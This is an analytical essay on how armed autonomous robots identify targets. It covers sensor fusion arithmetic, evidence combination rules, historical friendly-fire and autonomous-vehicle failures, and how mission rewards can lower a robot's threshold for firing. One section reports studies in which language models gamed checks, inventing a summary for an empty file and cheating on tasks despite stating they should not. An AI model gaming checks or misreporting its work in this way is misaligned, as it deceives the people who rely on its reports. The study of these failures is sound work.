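A colour camera records reflected light. It can show clothing, posture and the object in someone's hand, but it loses contrast in darkness, glare, fog, smoke and rain. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it works at night, and a person often stands out clearly against cooler soil or vegetation. *TriNetra* (2026), a study of surveillance cameras, reports that thermal images degrade too. One cause is thermal crossover, when the background reaches the same temperature as the target. For example, a sunlit wall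 may become as warm as a person on a hot afternoon.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. It captures shapes accurately, but *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) notes that the points it records thin out with range. A person 60 metres away returns roughly a ninth as many points as the same person at 20 metres. Radar measures distance and speed, and it works through smoke. Microphones can pick up a shot from behind a building, and software works out the direction of the sound from tiny differences in when it reaches each microphone. In a street, echoes can produce a false direction.

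Radar echoes from a human body are patchy, and they don't reliably show which part they came from. *mmTherm* (2026) therefore combines radar with a low-resolution thermal camera to estimate a person's pose. Some earlier systems filled the gaps using learned patterns of human posture, which made the estimated pose more plausible but added no new observation. If the radar misses a man's left arm, such a system may place the arm at his side when he is holding it up to surrender.

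A neural network compares the readings with patterns it learned in training and gives each possible label a raw score, z. A common formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences:

**pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]**

Suppose the labels are "rifle", "farm tool" and "tripod", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The formula gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. These percentages cover only the labels the designers chose, so the software has to divide 100% among those three even if the object is a man's crutch.

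A person with a rifle is also not necessarily a combatant. In many places farmers and shopkeepers own rifles, and a uniformed soldier is normally a lawful target even when unarmed. To classify someone as a combatant, the software needs evidence about clothing, place and behaviour, which is usually harder to interpret than the outline of a gun.

### What a 95% detector is worth on a street

Suppose there are 100 people on a street and 5 of them are combatants. A detector flags 95% of combatants, but also 5% of civilians. On average it will flag 4.75 of the 5 combatants and 4.75 of the 95 civilians, or 9.5 people. Half of the people it flags are civilians, so the confidence that a flagged person is a combatant should be 50%.

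The base rate (the share of combatants among everyone the sensor looks at) matters as much as the detector's quality. The same flag would be right 95% of the time if 50 of the 100 people were combatants, but 16% of the time if only one was.

Bayes' rule does the calculation in one step:

**odds after a flag = odds before × (share of combatants flagged ÷ share of civilians flagged)**

Before the detector's reading, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The reading multiplies them by 95 ÷ 5, or 19, which makes them 1 to 1, or 50%.

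If a second detector with the same error rates checks a person the first has flagged, the value of its result depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes.

| Second detector's answer | Relation between the two detectors' errors | Confidence that the person is a combatant |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Independent | 95% |
| Agrees | Second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 66% |
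| Agrees | Identical | 50% |
| Disagrees | Independent | 5% |

If the threshold for firing is 90%, as in the example given for the ethical governor, agreement between two independent detectors would clear the robot to fire, but agreement between two identical ones should not. Software that assumed the detectors were independent would calculate 95% in both cases and clear the robot to fire each time.

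Real pairs of detectors probably make some errors independently and others together. Smoke may block a colour camera's view but not a thermal camera's, which is a good reason to carry both. But a farmer with a hoe on his shoulder has much the same outline in both images, and two networks trained on similar images of fighters may both mistake the hoe for a rifle.

The base rate is also a guess, and it can change within minutes if civilians flee a market and fighters stay. If a commander hears that a village is hostile and sets the base rate at 50% instead of 5%, a single flag on a farmer would raise the robot's confidence to 95%, even though the sensor evidence is the same.

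### Combining readings that conflict

A robot can apply Bayes' rule again with every new reading, but it must not count the same evidence more than once. A camera may take 30 pictures a second, and the hoe may look like a rifle in all of them. Software that treated five successive pictures as readings from five independent detectors would multiply the odds that the farmer is a combatant by 19 for each picture, reaching about 130,000 to 1.

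Tracking software also has to decide which readings belong to which person. It predicts where each person should be next and discards readings that are too far from the prediction. A typical rule is to discard a reading if

**|reading − prediction| ÷ standard deviation > 3**

where the standard deviation is the size of error the software expects. If it expects a man at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a radar echo puts him at 24, the difference is eight standard deviations and the software ignores the echo.

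That is usually right, because the echo probably came off a parked car. But the rule works only if the prediction is accurate. Suppose a gunman runs behind a wall and stops, and a boy runs out at the far end just when the gunman would have appeared if he had kept running. The boy's position fits the prediction, so the software may label him as the gunman.

Designers can also give less weight to a sensor that is working badly. *TriNetra* calculates a reliability score between 0 and 1 for the thermal camera, based on the contrast and sharpness of its picture and how well it matches the colour picture. Tracking that used the score did only about as well as a standard tracker called ByteTrack, and slightly worse when the thermal picture was saturated, a condition in which the score should help. Because the score depends partly on agreement with the colour camera, smoke that blocks the colour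 camera's view could also lower the score of a thermal camera that is working well.

Dempster-Shafer theory offers another way to combine sensors. It lets a sensor put some of its belief on "farmer or fighter" without dividing that belief between the two. Dempster's rule then multiplies the beliefs of two sensors, throws away the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest:

**m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − K)**

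Here m is the belief a sensor gives to a possibility, and K is the total belief in contradictory combinations.

Dempster's rule has long been controversial, mainly because of an example devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh and described in *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*. One doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The rule discards both main diagnoses because they contradict each other, making a brain tumour certain.

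*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* repeats the example with milder numbers, which are easy to transfer to a street. Suppose a colour camera gives 0.9 to "farmer" and 0.1 to "fighter", while a thermal camera gives 0.9 to "medic" and 0.1 to "fighter". K is 0.99. Each camera puts the chance that the man is a fighter at only 10%, yet Dempster's rule makes it a certainty. Other rules treat the conflict differently:

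| Rule | What happens to the conflicting belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discarded | Fighter 1.00 |
| Yager | Moved to "unknown" | Unknown 0.99, fighter 0.01 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moved to "one or the other" | Farmer or medic 0.81, farmer or fighter 0.09, medic or fighter 0.09, fighter 0.01 |

Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule would both keep the robot from firing. Dubois and Prade's rule is more informative because it assigns most of the belief to two kinds of people the robot may not attack.

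Much of the trouble comes from the colour camera giving "medic" a probability of zero and the thermal camera giving "farmer" zero. Bayesian multiplication with equal starting odds would produce the same false certainty. If each camera instead gave 0.01 to the label it had ruled out and 0.89 to its most probable label, the combined belief in "fighter" would drop from 100% to 36%. This is well below any sensible threshold, but still more than three times the probability either camera gave it.

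Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that nobody should use its result without checking how large the conflict is. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts this but objects that no theory shows in advance when the result is trustworthy. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, defends the rule under a different mathematical model. As recently as 2025, *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* proposed replacing the rule in cases of high conflict.

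An armed robot could use K directly while this dispute continues. A K of 0.99 means that the cameras disagree almost completely, so the robot could hold fire and look from another angle before combining their readings. That would be more cautious than the language models in WARBENCH were when reports conflicted. It is difficult to choose the value of K at which the robot should hold fire, because sensors on a battlefield will rarely agree perfectly.

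### When the confidence figure is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that the robot's confidence figures are calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 90% of the labels assigned a confidence of 0.9 are correct. If the detector labels 200 people with a confidence of 0.9 and only 140 of the labels are correct, its accuracy for that group is 70%. A threshold of 0.90 would still let the robot fire at those people, even though 60 of the labels are wrong.

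A detector that is well calibrated in the laboratory can be badly calibrated on the street. If its developers tuned it on images in which half the people were combatants, it would correctly assign 95% confidence that a person it flagged was a combatant. On a street where 5 in 100 people are combatants, the correct figure would be 50%, but the software would still report 95%.

This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets. People can also cause a shift on purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let US Marines try to cause one against a detector from its Squad X programme. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes the trial, drawing on *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre, who had earlier worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons.

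Engineers spent a week training a sensor to identify Marines in the field, according to WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023). They then put it in the open, and the Marines tried to reach it undetected. Phil Root, DARPA's deputy director, told Scharre that eight Marines tried and "not a single one got detected", quoted in PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and approached disguised as a tree, with his smile visible.

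According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the likely explanation is that the algorithm had learned to detect humans walking. This is one anecdote about an old system, and developers now train detectors on far more varied images. Still, the Marines needed only a day to find the gaps, and a real enemy would have more time and a stronger motive.

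Missing a Marine mainly endangers the robot's own side, but the same failure could kill civilians. A family sheltering under a tarpaulin may be as hard to recognise as two Marines under a box. If the robot missed the family, the ethical governor's estimate of civilian harm would leave them out.

### Camouflage, smoke and cover

Extra wavelengths can help a robot find people who are hiding. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied pictures of camouflaged objects taken in eight bands of light, two of them in the near-infrared, just beyond what people can see. The typical contrast between object and background was about twice as high in the near-infrared bands as in visible light.

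Gupta and Gupta then measured how accurately software could outline the objects in 500 test pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their system scored 0.707 with ordinary colour pictures and 0.805 with all eight bands. An older system called PCNet improved from 0.149 to 0.386. The test covered camouflaged objects in general, and the gain may be smaller for soldiers because some military uniforms are made to blend into foliage in the near-infrared.

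Leaves are a different problem because they block the view completely in places. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes work by Schedl and colleagues, who combined thermal images from several positions so that gaps in one view filled in the blocked parts of another. Of their system's detections, 96% were people (its precision), and it found 93% of the people present (its recall). Precision depends on the base rate, so it would probably fall in a forest with fewer people. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) explores a cheaper approach, using a smartphone with a thermal camera and a simulated forest.

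Much of this research is for search and rescue, where it is enough to detect that someone is there. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* provides recordings of people in many poses, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. These could help an infantry robot detect a wounded soldier on the ground, who looks little like the pedestrians in datasets for self-driving cars. They would not help it determine which side the soldier was on or whether he was still fighting.

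Detecting hidden weapons would also help the robot tell a fighter from a bystander. *DEF-YOLO* (2025) describes a system that does this with thermal cameras and was trained and tested on 6,000 images. A weapon shows up best when its temperature differs most from the body's. A cold pistol under a coat would therefore stand out at first and presumably fade as it warmed up. A cold bottle of water might produce a similar patch in the image.

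Decoys exploit the robot's reliance on appearance. A dummy in uniform with a heater inside could fool both a colour camera and a thermal camera, and combining their readings would increase the robot's confidence in the false identification. If the dummy stood in the window of an occupied house, the robot might fire on the family inside.

### Friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

Some of the best-documented failures of target identification happened in the open sky, where the task should be easier than on the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

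The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's radar tracked something descending towards it. The battery also sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world instead of the threat Iraq was known to pose.

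The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the crew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. The army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

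The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, or about 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. As a rough illustration, we can take that ratio as the base rate and assume that missiles never reply and that 1 friendly flight in 100 fails to reply. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, from about 1:4,500 to about 1:45, so the chance that a silent object is a missile is still only about 2%.

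The flight path added some evidence, but the broad criteria limited its value. IFF may also have failed more often than 1 time in 100, because the Board found that the encrypted version had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. The matching reports left all three crews "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile.

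*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the error to radar interference, which created a track where there was no missile. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for decades. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and if the interference affected both, the second was not an independent check on the first.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. The officer in charge now ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on White's jet instead. In the Washington Post's account, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

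Operators can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, and an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He had warned about the dangers of this kind of automation in a 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The two shootdowns also show that a tiny error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken when friendly aircraft far outnumber targets. The Patriots fired on only 2 of about 41,000 friendly flights, but they carried out 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

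The army later added checks and taught crews to question the computer's labels, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that early accounts conflicted, with some blaming a Patriot and others a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so the case is not yet evidence about the Patriot's software.

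### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

The Patriot's computer settled on the wrong label. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, never settled on one, and on 18 March 2018 it killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US inquiry, reconstructed what the software did:

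| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
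| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car recorded no sensor failures. But whenever the software relabelled an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept treating a woman crossing the road as something that had just appeared. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car had enough time to stop. Based on the speeds and braking limits in the inquiry, it would have needed a little over 40 metres, and 2.6 seconds before impact it was still nearly 50 metres away. By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed.

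The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also planned to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

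The operator had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

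After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. An infantry robot would need the same correction. A label that keeps switching between "rifle" and "farm tool" also shows that the classification is uncertain, even if the software assigns each label high confidence.

The car could have avoided the woman without knowing what she was, but a robot needs to know what it is shooting at, so delay is more useful before firing than before braking. The car's one-second pause before braking took away a chance to slow down, whereas a longer pause before firing would probably have saved the Tornado. A designer should therefore not give the gun and the brakes the same default, although waiting to fire can also get people killed if the figure in the doorway is about to shoot at the squad.

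### When every source agrees

Human leaders can also be misled by sources that agree. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

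The agreement between the three sources may have added much less evidence than it seemed to, as with the two Patriot batteries. If the snipers and machine-gunners had heard about the intercepts, they were already expecting to see the enemy, and exhaustion and smoke could have affected both teams.

Ramos argues that machines cannot replace human judgement in close combat and should inform the decision to kill but not make it. The case is weak evidence that people identify targets more accurately than machines, because experienced soldiers with good equipment made the mistake.

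Ramos also suggests that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But all of Ramos's sources agreed, so there was no contradiction to flag. The software would have needed a source prone to different errors, such as a live map of each Ranger's position. An infantry robot could carry such a map, but if its radio link failed, the map would show only where the soldiers had been at that moment.

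## When the evidence contradicts the mission

A robot with excellent sensors can still attack the wrong people if its order assumes something that is no longer true. Suppose an officer sees fighters enter a house and orders a robot to clear it, assuming that everyone inside is hostile. By the time the robot arrives, the fighters have left through the back and a family has moved in. The robot's cameras detect five people sitting on the floor, two of them small, and its software estimates a 30% chance that any one of them is a combatant. Unless its designers added a step that compares the order's assumptions with this estimate, the robot cannot detect that the reason for the order no longer holds.

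Robotics researchers call the mistaken assumption a false premise. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of when robots should decline an instruction, uses the term for instructions that a robot could carry out but that presuppose something the scene contradicts. It treats impossible instructions separately. People notice when a robot fails to get through a bricked-up door, but if it clears a house full of civilians, nobody may learn that the premise was false until soldiers go in afterwards.

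### How a reward lowers the threshold for firing

A short calculation shows how a mission can defeat the evidence. Let p be the probability that the target is a combatant, G the value of hitting a combatant, and L the cost of killing a civilian. Holding fire is worth 0. The expected value of firing is then

**pG − (1 − p)L**

The robot fires when this is above zero, which means when

**p > L ÷ (L + G)**

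With G = 1 and L = 19, killing one civilian cancels out the value of hitting nineteen combatants. The threshold for firing is a 95% probability (19 ÷ 20) that the target is a combatant, so the robot does not fire at the family.

Now suppose the designers worry that the robot will wait outside every house, and add a reward B for completing an engagement, whoever it hits. Firing gains B in every case, so the rule becomes

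**p > (L − B) ÷ (L + G)**

| Reward for completing the engagement (B) | Confidence needed to fire | At the house, where p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | Holds fire |
| 4 | 75% | Holds fire |
| 9 | 50% | Holds fire |
| 14 | 25% | Fires |
| 19 | 0% | Fires |

At B = 19 the reward offsets the penalty for killing a civilian, so any chance of hitting a combatant is enough to make the robot fire. Above 19, it fires even when it is certain that the target is a civilian, so its sensor readings no longer affect the decision.

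Designers could create the same effect without meaning to reward killing. If the robot loses C points for returning with the mission unfinished, the threshold falls to (L − B − C) ÷ (L + G), so the penalty has the same effect as an equal bonus for attacking. Raising L, the penalty for civilian deaths, would correct this only if the increase were large. With B = 9, L would have to rise from 19 to 199 to bring the threshold back to 95%, and a more urgent mission with a larger B would lower the threshold again.

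A mission's importance can matter to proportionality but not to distinction, because the value of the house does not make the people in it any more likely to be fighters. B therefore does not belong in this calculation.

### What a fixed threshold prevents

The simplest fix is to let the robot fire only if p is at least 0.95, however many points the attack would earn. The ethical governor uses this kind of fixed threshold, which would stop the objective from directly outweighing the evidence.

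A robot can still fire despite strong contrary evidence if its starting estimate is too high. Suppose an officer says "everyone in this building is hostile", and the software uses that claim to set its starting probability that a person inside is a combatant. A sensor then gives a reading that is 19 times as likely from a civilian as from a combatant. A starting estimate of 99% would fall to 84%, and the robot would hold fire, but an estimate of 99.9% would fall only to 98%, and the robot would fire. If the software took the officer literally and started at 100%, no reading could lower the estimate.

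Taking repeated pictures also makes it more likely that a harmless object will pass a confidence threshold. Suppose the robot is more than 95% confident that a farmer's hoe is a weapon in 2% of pictures, and it may fire as soon as one picture passes that threshold. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 pictures would pass would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Successive pictures are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but a robot that gains by firing has a reason to keep looking until one picture permits a shot. Designers could require it to combine a set number of pictures before deciding.

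Training can also inflate the recognition software's confidence scores, though less visibly. If developers train the software and the planner together on mission results, the software may learn to give high scores because they lead to rewards. Training the two separately would remove that incentive.

### Four ways the conflict can end

A robot at the house could go wrong in four different ways:

| Failure | What happens at the house |
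|---|---|
| The objective overrides the evidence | The software estimates 30%, but the reward for clearing the house is large enough for the robot to fire |
| The software reinterprets the evidence to fit the plan | It has already labelled the occupants as fighters, so it classifies the small figures as crouching men |
| Two commands balance | The order draws the robot towards the door, a rule about civilians pushes it away, and it goes back and forth in the street |
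| Nothing marks the situation as new | Its developers never trained it on families in houses under attack, so it carries on as it would in any other house |

Three of these faults can produce the same burst of gunfire, but they need different repairs. To tell the faults apart, investigators would need the robot's recorded estimates. If it fired when its estimate was 30%, the reward or the threshold was probably at fault. An estimate of 97% would point to the recognition software or the robot's starting assumption.

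### When the score outweighs the facts

Language models trained with rewards sometimes ignore facts they have plainly registered. This is a form of specification gaming, which means acting in a way that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models for specification gaming in eight settings, one of which resembles the order to clear the house.

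A model had to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, and save the answers. One task was to summarise an article, but the file was empty. The instructions said a program would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the checking program, and invented a summary. The empty file contradicted the assignment's assumption that there was an article, but only a finished answer would score.

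Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four models before and after they were trained to reason with reinforcement learning. After the training, all four gamed their instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. The researchers could not examine how the leading companies train their models, so they do not know which part of the training causes the increase.

Newer models have the same problem. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave nine current AI agents difficult assignments along with chances to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command. A robot might therefore write that it should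 hold fire and then fire anyway.

The tasks were mostly office work, coding and puzzles, so the rates do not predict how often a robot would shoot a civilian. The closest military parallel may be false reporting. A robot that earns credit for every room it reports clear could report a room clear without entering it, and the soldiers behind it would then walk into an unchecked room.

### The airliner that seemed to descend

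People can also fit the evidence to the plan, with no points at stake. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The cruiser was fighting Iranian speedboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what the crew did:

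1. The force's standing guidance was to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".
2. An operator picked up a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and attached it to the airliner. It may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept reading signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner left. Nobody received the code from the airliner again.
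3. A petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The ship's recorded data showed it climbing throughout.
4. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the altitude increasing.
5. The captain ordered the launch, less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat.

The investigation attributes the false report of a descent partly to stress and "scenario fulfillment", the habit that Arkin hopes robots will avoid. Three other crew members supported the report, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

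The crew also had an explanation for nearly everything that suggested an airliner. The aircraft gave off no fighter radar signals, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off. It was in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian code, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that an attacker might do both as a disguise. All this was true, but a reading that an attacker and an airliner are equally likely to produce should not change the estimate either way. Such readings are common in streets. As Ramos points out, a person at an upstairs window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire.

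When readings are ambiguous, the decision depends largely on the starting assumption. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, which made an airliner more likely. But F-14s had recently flown from the same airport, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the ship was already under fire. Crowe thought the captain was entitled to treat the aircraft as part of the battle "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." Under that rule, the captain could treat an airliner as hostile unless he had evidence that it was civilian.

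The 1988 investigators never satisfactorily explained the altitude error, and its cause is still uncertain. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, gives a simpler explanation than stress. The captain asked about the aircraft by its original track number, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer "descending" described the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, examines the same possibility. Reviewers also disagreed about the error's importance. Crowe doubted that it settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

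A robot does not suffer combat stress, but its software could swap two track numbers. It could also give too much weight to a label based on one doubtful signal, then discount evidence that contradicts the label.

David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. His ship had also received the F-14 label, but he saw a steady climb and no F-14 signals, and the aircraft did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. According to Cox, he kept his judgement to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced Aegis radar system, had better information.

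The case gives some support to automation. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But Aegis only measured the aircraft's climb correctly. It could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to identify it, whereas an infantry robot would have to do both.

### When two commands cancel out

Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" is a thought experiment about a robot that can neither complete its mission nor give it up. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool where it would be in danger. Speedy must obey orders and protect itself, and orders normally take priority. But this order was given casually, and the makers had strengthened Speedy's self-protection because the robot was expensive. Speedy ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two rules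 are equally strong.

A stronger order may not free the robot. Suppose the order pulls it forward with a strength of 10, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 1,000 ÷ r², where r is its distance from the pool in metres. The two balance at 10 metres. Raising the strength of the order to 40 moves the balance point to 5 metres, where the robot is still stuck. In the story, the men put acid in Speedy's path to drive it back to them, but it settles into a different route. Ordering it to return also fails. Then one of the men walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy rescues him because the rule against letting a human come to harm outranks the other two rules.

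The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often real robots would stall. But some real route planners combine an attraction to the goal with a repulsion from obstacles, and these can get stuck for the same reason. At the house, a robot going back and forth would be better for the family than one that fired, but it could still block the squad's way out or draw fire onto the street. Strictly ranking the commands would usually break the tie, as would a time limit after which the robot withdraws and reports.

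### Carrying on in a new situation

Waymo's driverless cars are a recent example of machines that kept going when the situation required a different action. On 11 November 2026 California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three cars recently entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the blockade as a traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

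A trip along a freeway depends on the freeway being open. A human driver would normally take patrol cars blocking the lanes as an instruction to stay back. Software that classified them only as slow vehicles could have tried to overtake them. This is one possible explanation, since the public accounts do not establish what the self-driving cars recognised. They may have failed to detect the closure, or detected it and planned badly.

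The regulator found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures, and Waymo had paused freeway service in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled these zones. Months of work had not solved the problem, even though construction zones were a known hazard. An army would have to prepare its robots for scenes that the enemy can change on purpose.

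Learned goals can fail in a similar way. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

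Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals form. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. The agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't. Brown and Young then retrained copies of these agents to seek other objects, and tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects each, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

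The agents did not wander at random. Brown and Young gave each object a score, s, for each agent, and modelled the chance that the agent would choose object A over object B as

**1 ÷ [1 + exp(s_B − s_A)]**

If A's score is 2 higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A about 88% of the time. In about 90% of the pairs held out for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have.

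A robot trained to attack soldiers in helmets, and later retrained to attack only people with rifles, may head for a rescue worker in a helmet if the first preference persists. The agents in this study were small and lived in simple mazes, so the size of the effect may be different in infantry robots. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a final round of training in the laws of war would erase what a robot had learned from combat exercises.

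Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation need different fixes. When the model invented a summary, its checking program rewarded the wrong thing, and a better program would have caught the invention. CoinRun's designers correctly rewarded reaching the coin, but they needed more varied training levels because theirs never separated the coin from the right-hand wall.

### Making the machine doubt its order

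One remedy is to make the robot uncertain about its objective. Let q be the probability that the officer would still want the attack after seeing what the robot sees. The robot then counts only that share of the reward:

**p > (L − qB) ÷ (L + G)**

With B = 14, the threshold is 25% if q is 1, 60% if q is 0.5, and 88% if q is 0.1. At the house, where p is 30%, the robot holds fire when q is below about 0.93, so in this example a little doubt is enough to stop it. The same kind of doubt may also make a machine more willing to accept being switched off.

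However, q, the probability the robot assigns to its order being valid, has to fall when the robot sees five people sitting on a floor. Somebody must program or train the robot to connect that scene to the purpose of the order, which requires much of the judgement that the robot lacks. If the robot treats every order as certainly valid, q stays at 1 and the formula changes nothing.

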